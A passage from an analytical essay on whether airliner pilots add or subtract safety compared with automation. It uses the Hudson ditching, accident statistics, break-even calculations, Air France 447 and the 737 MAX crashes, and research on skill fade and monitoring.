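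Sullenberger told investigators much the same, without the numbers. He said turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. The river was the only other place he could see that was long, wide and smooth enough to land on.

### A planner with 28 seconds to spare

Software could have shortened the delay. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, wrote a program that searches for a glide path to a runway from an aircraft's position, height and heading. It relies on the glide ratio, which is the distance an aircraft covers for each foot of height it loses. For an A320 flying straight without thrust, they used 17.25. When the aircraft banks at an angle θ, the ratio drops to 17.25 × cos θ. The radius of the turn is

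r = v²/(G tan θ)

where v is the airspeed and G is the acceleration due to gravity. A steeper bank therefore costs more height per foot flown, but makes the turn shorter. At the A320's best gliding speed of 225 knots, a half-turn at 30° of bank covers about 24,400 feet and costs about 1,640 feet of height. At 45° it covers about 14,100 feet and costs about 1,160. The steeper turn saves some 480 feet, enough to glide another mile and a half.

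Paul and colleagues then ran the program from the aircraft's recorded position at four-second intervals after the captain said "birds". It found a path to LaGuardia from positions up to 28 seconds after that call. At 28 seconds, the aircraft could reach only runway 13, and it needed a 45° bank, which is much steeper than airline pilots normally use. With a glide ratio of 19, to allow for some remaining thrust from the left engine, the program found paths from positions up to 36 seconds after the call.

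Twenty-eight seconds after the bird strike, the captain was making his distress call or had just finished it. At 36 seconds he was repeating the heading the controller had given him. The aircraft was already turning left, but the crew did not rule out LaGuardia until a minute after the strike. People need time to notice, diagnose, talk and decide, and a program could have done some of that work in a second or two. Paul and colleagues concluded that with this information the pilots could have avoided landing on water.

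That conclusion is too strong. The calculation does not account for pilot error, changes in the wind or uncertainty about the remaining thrust, all of which the researchers left for future work. It also leaves out buildings and other obstacles. A pilot following one of the last paths would have had to fly a steep turn almost exactly right, without power and low over a city.

The starting heights are also questionable. The study gives the aircraft's peak height as 3,352 feet, while the NTSB gives about 3,060, possibly because the two corrected the altimeter reading differently. At a glide ratio of 17.25, the extra 290 feet adds almost a mile of gliding, so if the lower figure is right, the last runway went out of reach in less than 28 seconds. The investigators' failed run after 35 seconds fits the shorter limit better than the longer one, though a single run is limited evidence.

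The program also ranks the paths it finds, using measures such as the number of turns and how steeply the aircraft banks near the ground. But it scores each path only against the others on the list, so the top-ranked path can still be one that no sensible pilot would attempt.

The program's list of landing sites also contained only runways, so it had nothing to suggest once the last one was out of reach, although the crew could still land on the Hudson. The researchers called the river a very reasonable place to land and proposed adding rivers, lakes and highways to a later version. The program also never found a path to a runway at Teterboro, although the researchers had landed there themselves in a simulator.

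### What would have replaced the crew

A 2009 A320 with nobody in the cockpit would almost certainly have crashed, because its autopilot could not look for a place to land. But no airline would fly that aircraft without pilots, so the fair comparison is with an airliner designed to fly without a crew.

Such an aircraft would presumably carry a glide planner, a map of possible landing places and a rule for starting the APU. It could have begun its turn within a few seconds. The simulator runs suggest that its chance of reaching a runway would then have been roughly even, or better if it flew more precisely than the pilots did. But it would first have had to work out that neither engine would recover, which the engine computers of the time couldn't indicate. It would also have needed a way to compare the risk of trying for a runway with the risk of landing on the river. Its designers would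 have had to think of the river in advance, which they might not have done before January 2009, though they surely would today.

The planner could also have helped the crew. Paul and colleagues designed it to advise pilots as well as to control drones, and a captain who saw a ranked list of runways five seconds after the strike would have had time to use it. The study therefore supports giving pilots better tools at least as much as it supports replacing them.

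Flight 1549 is stronger evidence for keeping a pilot in the cockpit than for keeping a second one. The first officer worked through the checklist, set the flaps and called out height and speed, while the captain flew, spoke to the controller and chose where to land. The NTSB partly credited their teamwork for the outcome. But the attempts to restart the engines could not have worked, and the captain had started the auxiliary power unit from memory. A lone captain would therefore have lost little by ignoring the checklist, although he could not have known that. He would, however, have had to set the flaps and monitor his speed by himself, and he was already having most trouble with speed.

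### Daylight, calm water and ferries

The investigators wrote that the success of the ditching "mostly resulted from a series of fortuitous circumstances". They listed good visibility, calm water, a very experienced crew, nearby boats, and rafts that the aircraft carried although this route did not require them.

The rafts and boats mattered because the water was 41°F (5°C), cold enough that sudden immersion can kill within three to five minutes. Water coming in at the back made the rear rafts unusable, but about 64 people got onto the two at the front, and many others stood on the wings. The first ferry arrived just under four minutes after touchdown, and the last one left with the remaining passengers 20 minutes later. Witnesses quoted in NBC New York's *Miracle on the Hudson Planes Performance* said the intact fuel tanks helped keep the aircraft afloat.

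Even so, the passengers were in more danger than the photographs suggest. About 70% had not watched any of the safety demonstration. Only four confirmed that they had put on a life vest and fastened its waist strap themselves. Rosenkrans (2010) argued in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* that inattention to briefings, life vests and the lines for holding on to the wings had added to the risk.

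On a dark night, or in a heavy swell far from any boat, the same decisions could have ended with many deaths. The investigators thought pilots would find it very hard to meet the ditching limits in the dark, because they had rarely done so even in simulated daylight. Judged by the number of survivors, equally good flying would therefore have looked worse in harder conditions.

Some of this was not luck, however, because the captain could see the light and the water and chose the river partly for those conditions. Half a minute before the plane hit the birds, he had remarked to the first officer on the view of the Hudson. At night or in a storm, he might have chosen differently. The rafts were more clearly luck, since he had no part in assigning an aircraft that carried them.

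The flight also had bad luck. January is one of the quietest months for bird strikes, and most happen much closer to the ground. Between 1990 and 2008, bird strikes in the United States damaged one engine on 3,239 turbine-powered aircraft, and two engines on only 108. Few of those crews probably lost nearly all their thrust, so Flight 1549 has few close parallels.

### Generalising from one flight

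The crew had no suitable checklist and no training for the situation. They considered two airports, judged correctly that they were unlikely to reach either, and chose to land on the river, an option that the best-known planning study left out eight years later. A faster decision might have saved the aircraft as well as the people. But the automation on board could not have made any such decision, so the pilots added a great deal on this flight.

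Flight 1549 shows that a crew can save an aircraft in this kind of emergency, but not how often crews do. Even if the flight had been picked at random from all such emergencies, it would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below 5%, because at any lower rate a crew would succeed less than one time in 20. People talk about the flight because everyone lived, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Estimating the rate would also require counting the emergencies in which crews failed.

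## How often pilots prevent accidents and how often they cause them

Judging what pilots add to safety means weighing rescues like the Hudson ditching against the accidents pilots cause. Critics of human pilots usually start with the share of accidents that involve human error. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a presentation by NASA researcher Holbrook (2019), cites an estimate of 70% to 80% for civil and military flying.

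Uber used this kind of argument in 2016, when it was planning a network of flying taxis. It named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want the path that "realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible". In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that this argument assumes people make flying less safe.

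### What the human-error share leaves out

The human-error share covers only flights that ended in an accident. Flights that pilots saved from crashing are recorded as ordinary arrivals, and without a count of those flights, nobody can tell whether removing pilots would make flying safer.

Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a problem from the Second World War. Allied planners mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and assumed the areas with the most holes needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, because they study flights that ended in accidents and seldom those that ended safely.

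The share of accidents involving human error can also rise without pilots getting any worse. Suppose airlines have 100 accidents a year, 40 involving human error and 60 caused by equipment alone. If engineers prevent 50 of the equipment accidents, the human-error share rises from 40% to 80%, because the same 40 accidents are now out of a total of 50.

Pilot error can also decline without flying getting safer. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) studied 558 mishaps at US airlines between 1983 and 2002. According to Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff*, mishaps caused by pilot error declined over the period but the overall mishap rate held steady, perhaps because ground staff and air traffic controllers made more mistakes.

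Some human errors happen only because people and machines share the work. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, reviewed 26 accidents and found that pilots had selected the wrong autopilot mode in 27% of them. A pilotless aircraft would have nobody on board to make that mistake, but its software would still have to choose the right mode. The group chose accidents relevant to how crews control the flight path, so the percentage doesn't apply to accidents in general.

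### 157,000 interventions per accident

A thought experiment in Holbrook's presentation compares pilots' successes with their failures. Between 2007 and 2016, jet airliners made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents, or one per 629,000 flights. If human error played a part in 80% of them, that makes 310 accidents, or one per 786,000 flights. Pilots also dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, which comes to 48.8 million interventions. That is about 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error, or about 180,000 if the human-error share is 70%.

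Holbrook used the numbers to show how much of pilots' work goes unrecorded. Others have since used the ratio to argue for the value of pilots. NASA researchers presented it in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the Air Line Pilots Association's magazine, and the association published an appeal against smaller crews alongside it. The ratio has no bearing on crew size, because it doesn't separate what the second pilot did from what one pilot could have done alone.

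The British pilots' union, BALPA, argues that pilots intervene far more often than this figure suggests, because it covers only malfunctions. PARC/CAST lends this some support, reporting that crews faced bad weather on almost 60% of normal flights and completed only one flight in ten as originally planned.

But the ratio counts every intervention, whatever would have happened without it, and only those errors that were followed by an accident. Most errors are harmless too. An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. In the data PARC/CAST used, 87% of these approaches ended in a landing within all the normal limits, and 10% in a safe landing that exceeded one of them, such as touching down slightly long. In the other 3%, the crew broke off the approach. A ratio of all interventions to all errors would be far below 157,000.

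The ratio also depends on how often aircraft malfunction. If malfunctions occurred on 40% of flights and crews handled them equally well, the ratio would double even though pilots were no more skilful.

### How serious the malfunctions are

The 20% comes from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and record what the crew has to deal with. PARC/CAST had results from 9,155 flights, and the observers recorded a malfunction as a threat on a fifth of them. "Threat" here means that the malfunction needed attention, not that the aircraft was about to crash.

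Pilots usually manage these malfunctions with checklists, and software could carry out many of those checklists. PARC/CAST also describes rare cases, such as Qantas 32, in which no checklist existed or several failures called for several checklists at once. Nobody knows what fraction of the 48.8 million interventions were such rare cases.

A malfunction was a factor in about four of the 26 accidents the group reviewed (15%). Malfunctions were no rarer on ordinary flights, where 20% had one. This may be because most malfunctions are trivial, or because crews handle even serious ones so well that few end in an accident. Malfunctions were more common, at over 50%, in the 20 major incidents the group reviewed, which it counts as cases where pilots succeeded.

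Some interventions are necessary only because designers expect a pilot to be there. PARC/CAST concluded that the aviation system "is designed to rely on" pilots to mitigate problems. For example, some holding patterns stored in flight management systems are wrong, so pilots have to check them. Regulators sometimes accept less precise equipment because they assume a pilot will make up for it. Engineers designing a pilotless aircraft would have to correct the data or build an automatic check, which would make the pilot's intervention unnecessary.

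Pilots can also turn a manageable malfunction into a disaster. In February 2015, one engine of TransAsia Flight 235 lost power just after take-off from Taipei. The captain shut down the working engine, and 43 people died.

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviews several attempts to measure how often crews respond badly. One study covered 476 accidents between 1990 and 2000 and put inappropriate responses at 25% in older aircraft and 4% in the latest. It used the manufacturer's manual as the standard, so a pilot who followed an airline's conflicting instructions counted as wrong.

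In a 1998 industry study, engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but accidents that combined an engine malfunction with an inappropriate crew response remained as frequent per departure. Crews must therefore have been responding worse to each malfunction, possibly because new pilots no longer started out as flight engineers. A third study examined 107 crew reports of emergencies and abnormal events, and in 25 of them the crew handled the situation well. This is not a success rate, because the reports are voluntary and crews have less reason to file one when all goes smoothly. Pilots did well in emergencies they had trained for, but many real emergencies differed from those in training.

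### The break-even point

A fair comparison would set accidents prevented against accidents caused. Let q be the share of interventions that prevent an accident that automation would not have prevented. With an intervention on 20% of flights, pilots prevent 0.2q accidents per flight. Assume for now that removing pilots would eliminate every accident involving human error, so that they cause one per 786,000 flights. Pilots then come out ahead if

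0.2q > 1/786,000, or q > 1/157,000

In other words, more than one intervention in 157,000 has to prevent an accident that automation would have let happen. Over the ten years in Holbrook's data, that would be more than 310 prevented accidents, or more than 31 a year.

The true value of q may be below one in 157,000, because q is the product of several small numbers. Suppose one malfunction in 1,000 would cause an accident if neither pilots nor automation responded, automation can't deal with one in 50 of those, and pilots rescue half of the ones it can't. Then q is one in 100,000, and pilots prevented 488 accidents in the decade while causing 310. If automation fails in only one in 100 of the dangerous cases, q is one in 200,000. Pilots then prevented 244 accidents, and flying would have been safer without them. Halving any one of the three inputs would have the same effect, and nobody has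 measured any of them.

Assuming that a pilotless aircraft would avoid all 310 accidents overstates the benefit of automation. Human error can include mistakes by mechanics and controllers, and in some situations software would have done no better than the crew. If automation would have avoided only half the accidents, the threshold drops to one intervention in 314,000.

Software would also cause accidents of its own. At one per two million flights, it would have caused 122 over the decade. Adding the 244 accidents that pilots prevented in the second example gives 366, which puts pilots ahead again. The threshold is therefore useful mainly for showing what researchers need to find out, and the 157,000 ratio does not show that pilots pass it.

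### Fatal accidents and current rates

These calculations weight all accidents equally, although most kill nobody. The Hudson ditching was itself an accident, so a simple count would not credit its crew for the 155 survivors.

Fatal accidents are much rarer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a two-in-ten-million chance of one on a commercial jet flight, or one per five million flights. If human error plays a part in 80% of these as well, pilots prevent as many fatal accidents as they help cause if they prevent one in every 1.25 million interventions. At 2007 to 2016 traffic levels, that means preventing about four a year.

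Rates in 2024 were similar. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one per 5.8 million. With so few accidents, the total could vary widely from year to year by chance alone, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 2.8 million to one per 14 million. The association put the rate for all accidents at 1.13 per million flights, or one per 880,000.

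Using that rate instead of the older one in Holbrook's calculation would raise the ratio from 157,000 to about 220,000. The increase is approximate because the two rates cover different sets of aircraft. It also wouldn't show that pilots had improved, since better engines or weather forecasts would raise the ratio too.

Commercial flying has become much safer while keeping two pilots in the cockpit. According to PARC/CAST, the fatality rate in US commercial flying fell by 83% under a programme that began in 1998 with a target date of 2007. The group credits the industry's safety record partly to more reliable engines, better training, and systems that warn crews about terrain and other aircraft. Equipment that helps pilots may therefore prevent some of the accidents attributed to human error, and a pilotless airliner would have to be safer than one whose crew has that equipment.

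### Recording what goes right

In a NASA study, Holbrook and colleagues tried to collect the missing evidence on successful flights. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe something unplanned that had happened on a routine flight. They also interviewed 12 experienced tower controllers. The researchers were looking for resilient behaviour, meaning adjustments that keep an operation going safely when conditions change. They sorted what they heard into four abilities: anticipating problems, monitoring for them, responding and learning.

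Pilots described listening to other crews on the radio, working out when they would need to "buy time", and giving tasks to the autopilot when they were busy. Ten of the 12 controllers thought they showed resilient behaviour at least once in every session at their position. Nine said that at least once a week they made a traffic decision that their written procedures did not specify. The sample was small, the participants were describing their own usefulness, and the researchers did not ask the pilots how often such events occurred.

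The team then looked for the same behaviour in flight recorder data. They took 500 flights that had been going too fast at 1,000 feet while descending, and 500 that had not. They trained a machine-learning program to recognise the conditions that usually lead to excessive speed, and used it to search the normal flights for cases where the risk had risen and then fallen. In one, the risk fell sharply after the selected speed was lowered. In another, it fell after the pilot reduced the rate of descent.

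A second analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Pilots must move the control surfaces through their full range before take-off, but can choose when to do it. None did this before starting to taxi, and almost half did it at the same right-angled turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. The researchers suggest that pilots at that turn have little navigating left and can tell that take-off is near.

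The recorder data therefore support what pilots say about planning ahead and managing their workload. But the data don't show why a pilot acted, and excessive speed at 1,000 feet seldom leads to a crash. So the study found evidence of good habits but didn't estimate how many accidents those habits prevent.

It did find one reason so little is known. NASA's incident reporting system had 47 categories for what had gone wrong and why, but only four for what a controller did about it. None of the controllers had used their own incident reports to describe what they did well. They regarded adapting to disruptions as "what they get paid to do". More recently, Matthews (2025), in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, used large language models to find such actions in the written accounts. This could produce many more examples, but people file these reports after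 something has gone wrong, so the reports still leave out uneventful flights.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study sponsored by the FAA, analysed 14 accidents between 1988 and 2018 in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. It separated routine flying from two harder kinds of work, adapting a known procedure and inventing a solution.

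In one of them, a TACA Boeing 737 lost both engines in heavy rain and hail near New Orleans in 1988. The crew had no checklist for a double engine failure, so they adapted the one for a single failure. The captain was preparing to ditch in a canal when the first officer spotted a grass levee beside it. They landed on the levee, and everyone survived. But the crew had chosen to fly between two severe storm cells shown on their radar, so a flight that counts as a rescue might also count as an error. The NTSB blamed water in the engines, and cited inadequate engine design and certification standards as contributing factors.

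Sarter and colleagues deliberately left out the crews' mistakes. In another of their cases, part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant was swept out, but the crew landed with everyone else alive. The captain had noticed that the aircraft became harder to control below 170 knots, and kept his speed up for the landing. The NTSB also found that the crew had descended at 280 to 290 knots, although the emergency checklist called for limiting speed as much as possible if the structure might be damaged.

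Like the Hudson ditching, these 14 cases don't show how often crews save an aircraft, because the researchers picked them largely from a database of instructive accidents and the winners of a pilots' union award. If dramatic rescues are anywhere near as rare as this list implies, they prevent far fewer than the four fatal accidents a year that pilots need to prevent. Pilots would then have to prevent the rest by dealing with problems early enough that no accident report is written.

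To find out whether they do, observers would need to judge what would have happened without each intervention. SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk on flight-test safety, presents a scale that could at least separate trivial interventions from the rest. Researchers could also run the same malfunctions in a simulator with and without a pilot's help, much as they have done to compare crew sizes, but they would need automation designed to fly alone.

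### Deliberate crashes

Pilots can also crash aircraft deliberately, and accident statistics may leave these crashes out. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit during the cruise. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilot had practised selecting the same altitude on the outbound flight that morning, and that he had not told the airline he was mentally ill.

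The International Air Transport Association left the crash out of its 2015 accident total because it was deliberate. Investigators also concluded that the captain of an LAM Mozambique jet deliberately crashed it in 2013, killing 33 people. Two deliberate crashes in 244 million flights is one per 122 million. The rates used earlier imply about 39 fatal accidents involving human error over the same decade, so adding these two increases the total by about 5%. This moves the threshold only from one intervention in 1.25 million flights to one in 1.19 million. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 might be a third case, but investigators could not establish why it disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board.

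Deliberate crashes are therefore too rare to change the comparison much, though they kill many people at once. A pilotless aircraft would remove the risk of a suicidal pilot, but someone might attack its software or radio link. There is no record from which to estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

Airlines can reduce the risk without removing pilots. After the Germanwings crash, the European regulator advised them to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, though in 2016 it let them decide based on their own risk assessments. Engineers could also design an autopilot to reject a target altitude below the surrounding mountains, or design aircraft to stop pilots from flying into the ground by hand. Overriding a pilot's manual control could be dangerous in an emergency, because software can't easily tell a suicidal descent from a necessary one, such as the descent to the Hudson.

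## Whether people stay able to take over from automation

One example in the break-even calculation assumed that pilots save half of the flights that automation cannot. The true share depends on how well they handle a takeover, in which a person takes control from automation, either by choice or because it has disengaged. The share may shrink as automation improves, because pilots who rarely have to take over get little practice at it.

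The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with industrial plants and gives some examples from cockpits. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much of a job as they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average, but months of watching a screen have made them less skilled. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

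Better automation can make flying safer even if it leaves pilots less able to take over. Suppose automation fails ten times in a million flights, and pilots fail to recover from 5% of these failures. That makes 0.5 accidents per million flights, and the pilots prevent another 9.5. Engineers then make the automation ten times as reliable, and the pilots, now out of practice, fail to recover 20% of the time. Accidents drop to 0.2 per million flights, and the pilots prevent 0.8, less than a tenth as many as before.

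A takeover can fail because people have lost the skills it requires, because they weren't watching closely enough to notice the problem, or because surprise keeps them from thinking clearly. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. Operators who have lost their sense of timing tend to overcorrect, so the process swings back and forth around its target. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own handling. Mental skills fade because people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it.

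Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director is a display that shows a pilot which way to steer.)

The pilots still flew well by hand. During the arrival, without either aid, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds. They missed four speeds when the autopilot was flying, but the difference could easily be chance.

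The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer, all but one could still tune the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the lowest permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

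The researchers also blocked the simulator's airspeed system, so every speed display was wrong, and disabled the warnings that would have reported the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots solved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the other half set off between four and 13.

Real crews should do better than this, because the researchers had told the second pilot in the simulator not to point out problems. The study can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses, since it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with a cleaner design, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and ability to do mental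 calculations deteriorated significantly.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

Even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens, according to experiments that Bainbridge cites. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

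About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time. That fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.83. The correlation also doesn't show that daydreaming eroded their skills, since some pilots may be less attentive and less careful in general.

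Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, review the evidence from real flights. In an NTSB study of 37 accidents caused by crews, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge each other adequately in 84% of cases. Like the human-error share, this figure leaves out flights on which the other pilot caught the error in time. Audits of more than 2,000 airline flights, which avoid this problem, found that crews failed to notice 64% of their unintentional errors, though most such errors do no harm.

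Boredom explains only some of these lapses. In NASA's review of 200 incident reports, 89% of monitoring errors happened while pilots were also doing something else, and 30% while one of them was programming the flight management system. Three-quarters happened during a climb, descent or approach, which are the busiest parts of a flight. The reports probably understate inattention during cruise, because pilots are unlikely to report a lapse if nothing goes wrong. But they suggest that automation can also distract pilots by giving them a computer to program.

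### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a mode that did not prevent a stall.

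French investigators reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders. The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved his sidestick sharply from side to side and pulled the nose up to 11° above the horizon. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings. He read out fault messages, noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

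After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying raised it and applied full power. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stopped at about the same time, because the computers reject readings of the angle of attack when the measured speed is below 60 knots. Whenever the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, which was wrong but silenced the warning. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

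The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so their problem was not quite one of lost skill. A few months earlier they had practised for unreliable airspeed, but that exercise was set just after take-off, they expected it, and it included no fault messages. On Flight 447 they received a stream of messages, none of which identified the cause. The investigators thought surprise explained the first sharp pull on the stick, but could not firmly explain why the pilot kept pulling. His colleague was slow to notice the climb, probably because he was busy diagnosing the fault.

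The captain had a different difficulty, because he had missed the events that led to the stall. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and tried everything, and he had under three minutes to work out what was happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

### The same accident, two remedies

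One argument for better training is that the pilots needed to do very little. They had to hold the nose and the engine thrust at known settings until the airspeed readings returned, which took 29 seconds on the left display and about a minute at most on the right. The investigators compared reports from 17 similar events and found that the crews had generally kept the aircraft close to its path, even though they rarely called for the official procedure and often disbelieved the stall warning.

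The same facts also support designing automation that doesn't hand control to the pilots. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, but then handed control to pilots whose instruments had just become unreliable. The investigators simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that if the pilot flying had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Software that kept the wings level and held pitch and thrust steady for a minute would probably have prevented the accident.

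For this failure, letting software respond so that the crew need not take over looks like the better remedy. Engineers knew that probes could ice over, and Airbus and Air France were already replacing them, having modified the first aircraft two days before the crash. The response is simple, and the fact that 17 crews did not follow the procedure suggests that more training would not have made every crew reliable. But such software works only for failures that engineers have foreseen. On a flight like United 232, the crew would still have to take over, and they would have even less experience of doing so.

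In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, calling them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each €225,000, the maximum (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). A lower court had cleared both in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The appeal court held that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training, Airways reported. Airbus (2026) is appealing, and points out that the ruling went against the public prosecutor's submissions.

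### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Flight 447 had to fly the plane after the autopilot stopped, whereas pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to work out how to stop software that was acting on false readings. The software, called MCAS, adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. It activated repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

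To counter MCAS, pilots needed to pull back on the control column and flip two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. Boeing had reasoned that pulling back would be enough, according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. The Lion Air crew and another crew who had flown the same aircraft the night before each took about eight seconds to respond. In a later simulator test, the column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations without any response from the pilot.

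The pilots also had to find the cause among many symptoms. The faulty sensor made the control column vibrate, which normally warns of a stall, and set off what Aerospace America called a deluge of alerts. The NTSB concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that this combination had not prompted the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. It said the FAA had let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond without clearly telling the manufacturers how to allow for several alerts at once. According to Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt, who had helped write the 2002 paper on monitoring and now chaired the NTSB, spoke of a "gap" between the assumptions and what the crews had faced.

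The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before had the same fault and landed safely. According to Aviation Safety Network, the captain's instruments were unreliable, so the co-pilot flew. After the software had pushed the nose down three times, the crew used the cut-out switches and continued to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. Fortune (2018) reported that the control column vibrated for almost all of the 90-minute flight, and quoted an expert who asked why the crew had carried on.

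Some pilots therefore blame the crew who crashed. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, argues that the crew could have survived by using the switches or by reducing power and returning to land. It also argues that the airline had put inexperienced, poorly trained pilots in the cockpit. The Indonesian investigators also found fault with the airline and the crew. But AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that they concluded the assumptions about pilots' responses "turned out to be incorrect", though these were consistent with industry guidelines.

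Even if better pilots would have survived, a manufacturer has to design for the pilots airlines employ. Three crews faced the fault, and only the one with a third pilot landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but Boeing's design relied on nearly every crew handling the fault.

The third pilot could think about the fault while the other two flew and worked through checklists. An extra pilot doesn't always help, though. Air France Flight 447 also had three pilots, but its captain came into the cockpit when the aircraft was already falling, whereas the off-duty Lion Air pilot had watched the problem develop from the start.

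### Manual flying and simulator training

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Some clearly wanted to, since at one automated plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Casner and colleagues also recommend more hand-flying without the flight director, but the pilots they studied were already good at hand-flying. Flying by hand while a computer still does the navigation gives little practice in the mental skills those pilots lacked. Hand-flying may help more with attention, since the pilots' minds wandered least when they flew without either aid.

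Casner's study found no sign that simulator practice helps pilots handle rare failures. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to recognise those rather than how to work out an unfamiliar one.

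Training pilots to handle surprise is particularly hard, because they expect something to go wrong in a simulator. After the Air France crash, the investigators recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, but warned that trainees who know the scenario won't experience the shock. Bainbridge suggested using rare failures that only the trainer knows about.

US Airways tried something similar. Its instructors occasionally introduced subtle faults in the simulator, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude. Sumwalt and colleagues report that trainees usually missed the fault the first time and sometimes the second, but by the third session they usually understood how to monitor better. This is promising, but the account comes from people involved in the programme and includes no comparison group, and the airline was still looking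 for a way to compare monitoring before and after the change. A pilot who has already missed two planted faults will also be looking for a third, unlike a pilot after a hundred uneventful flights. Twelve years later, Casner and colleagues were unsure whether people can get better at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

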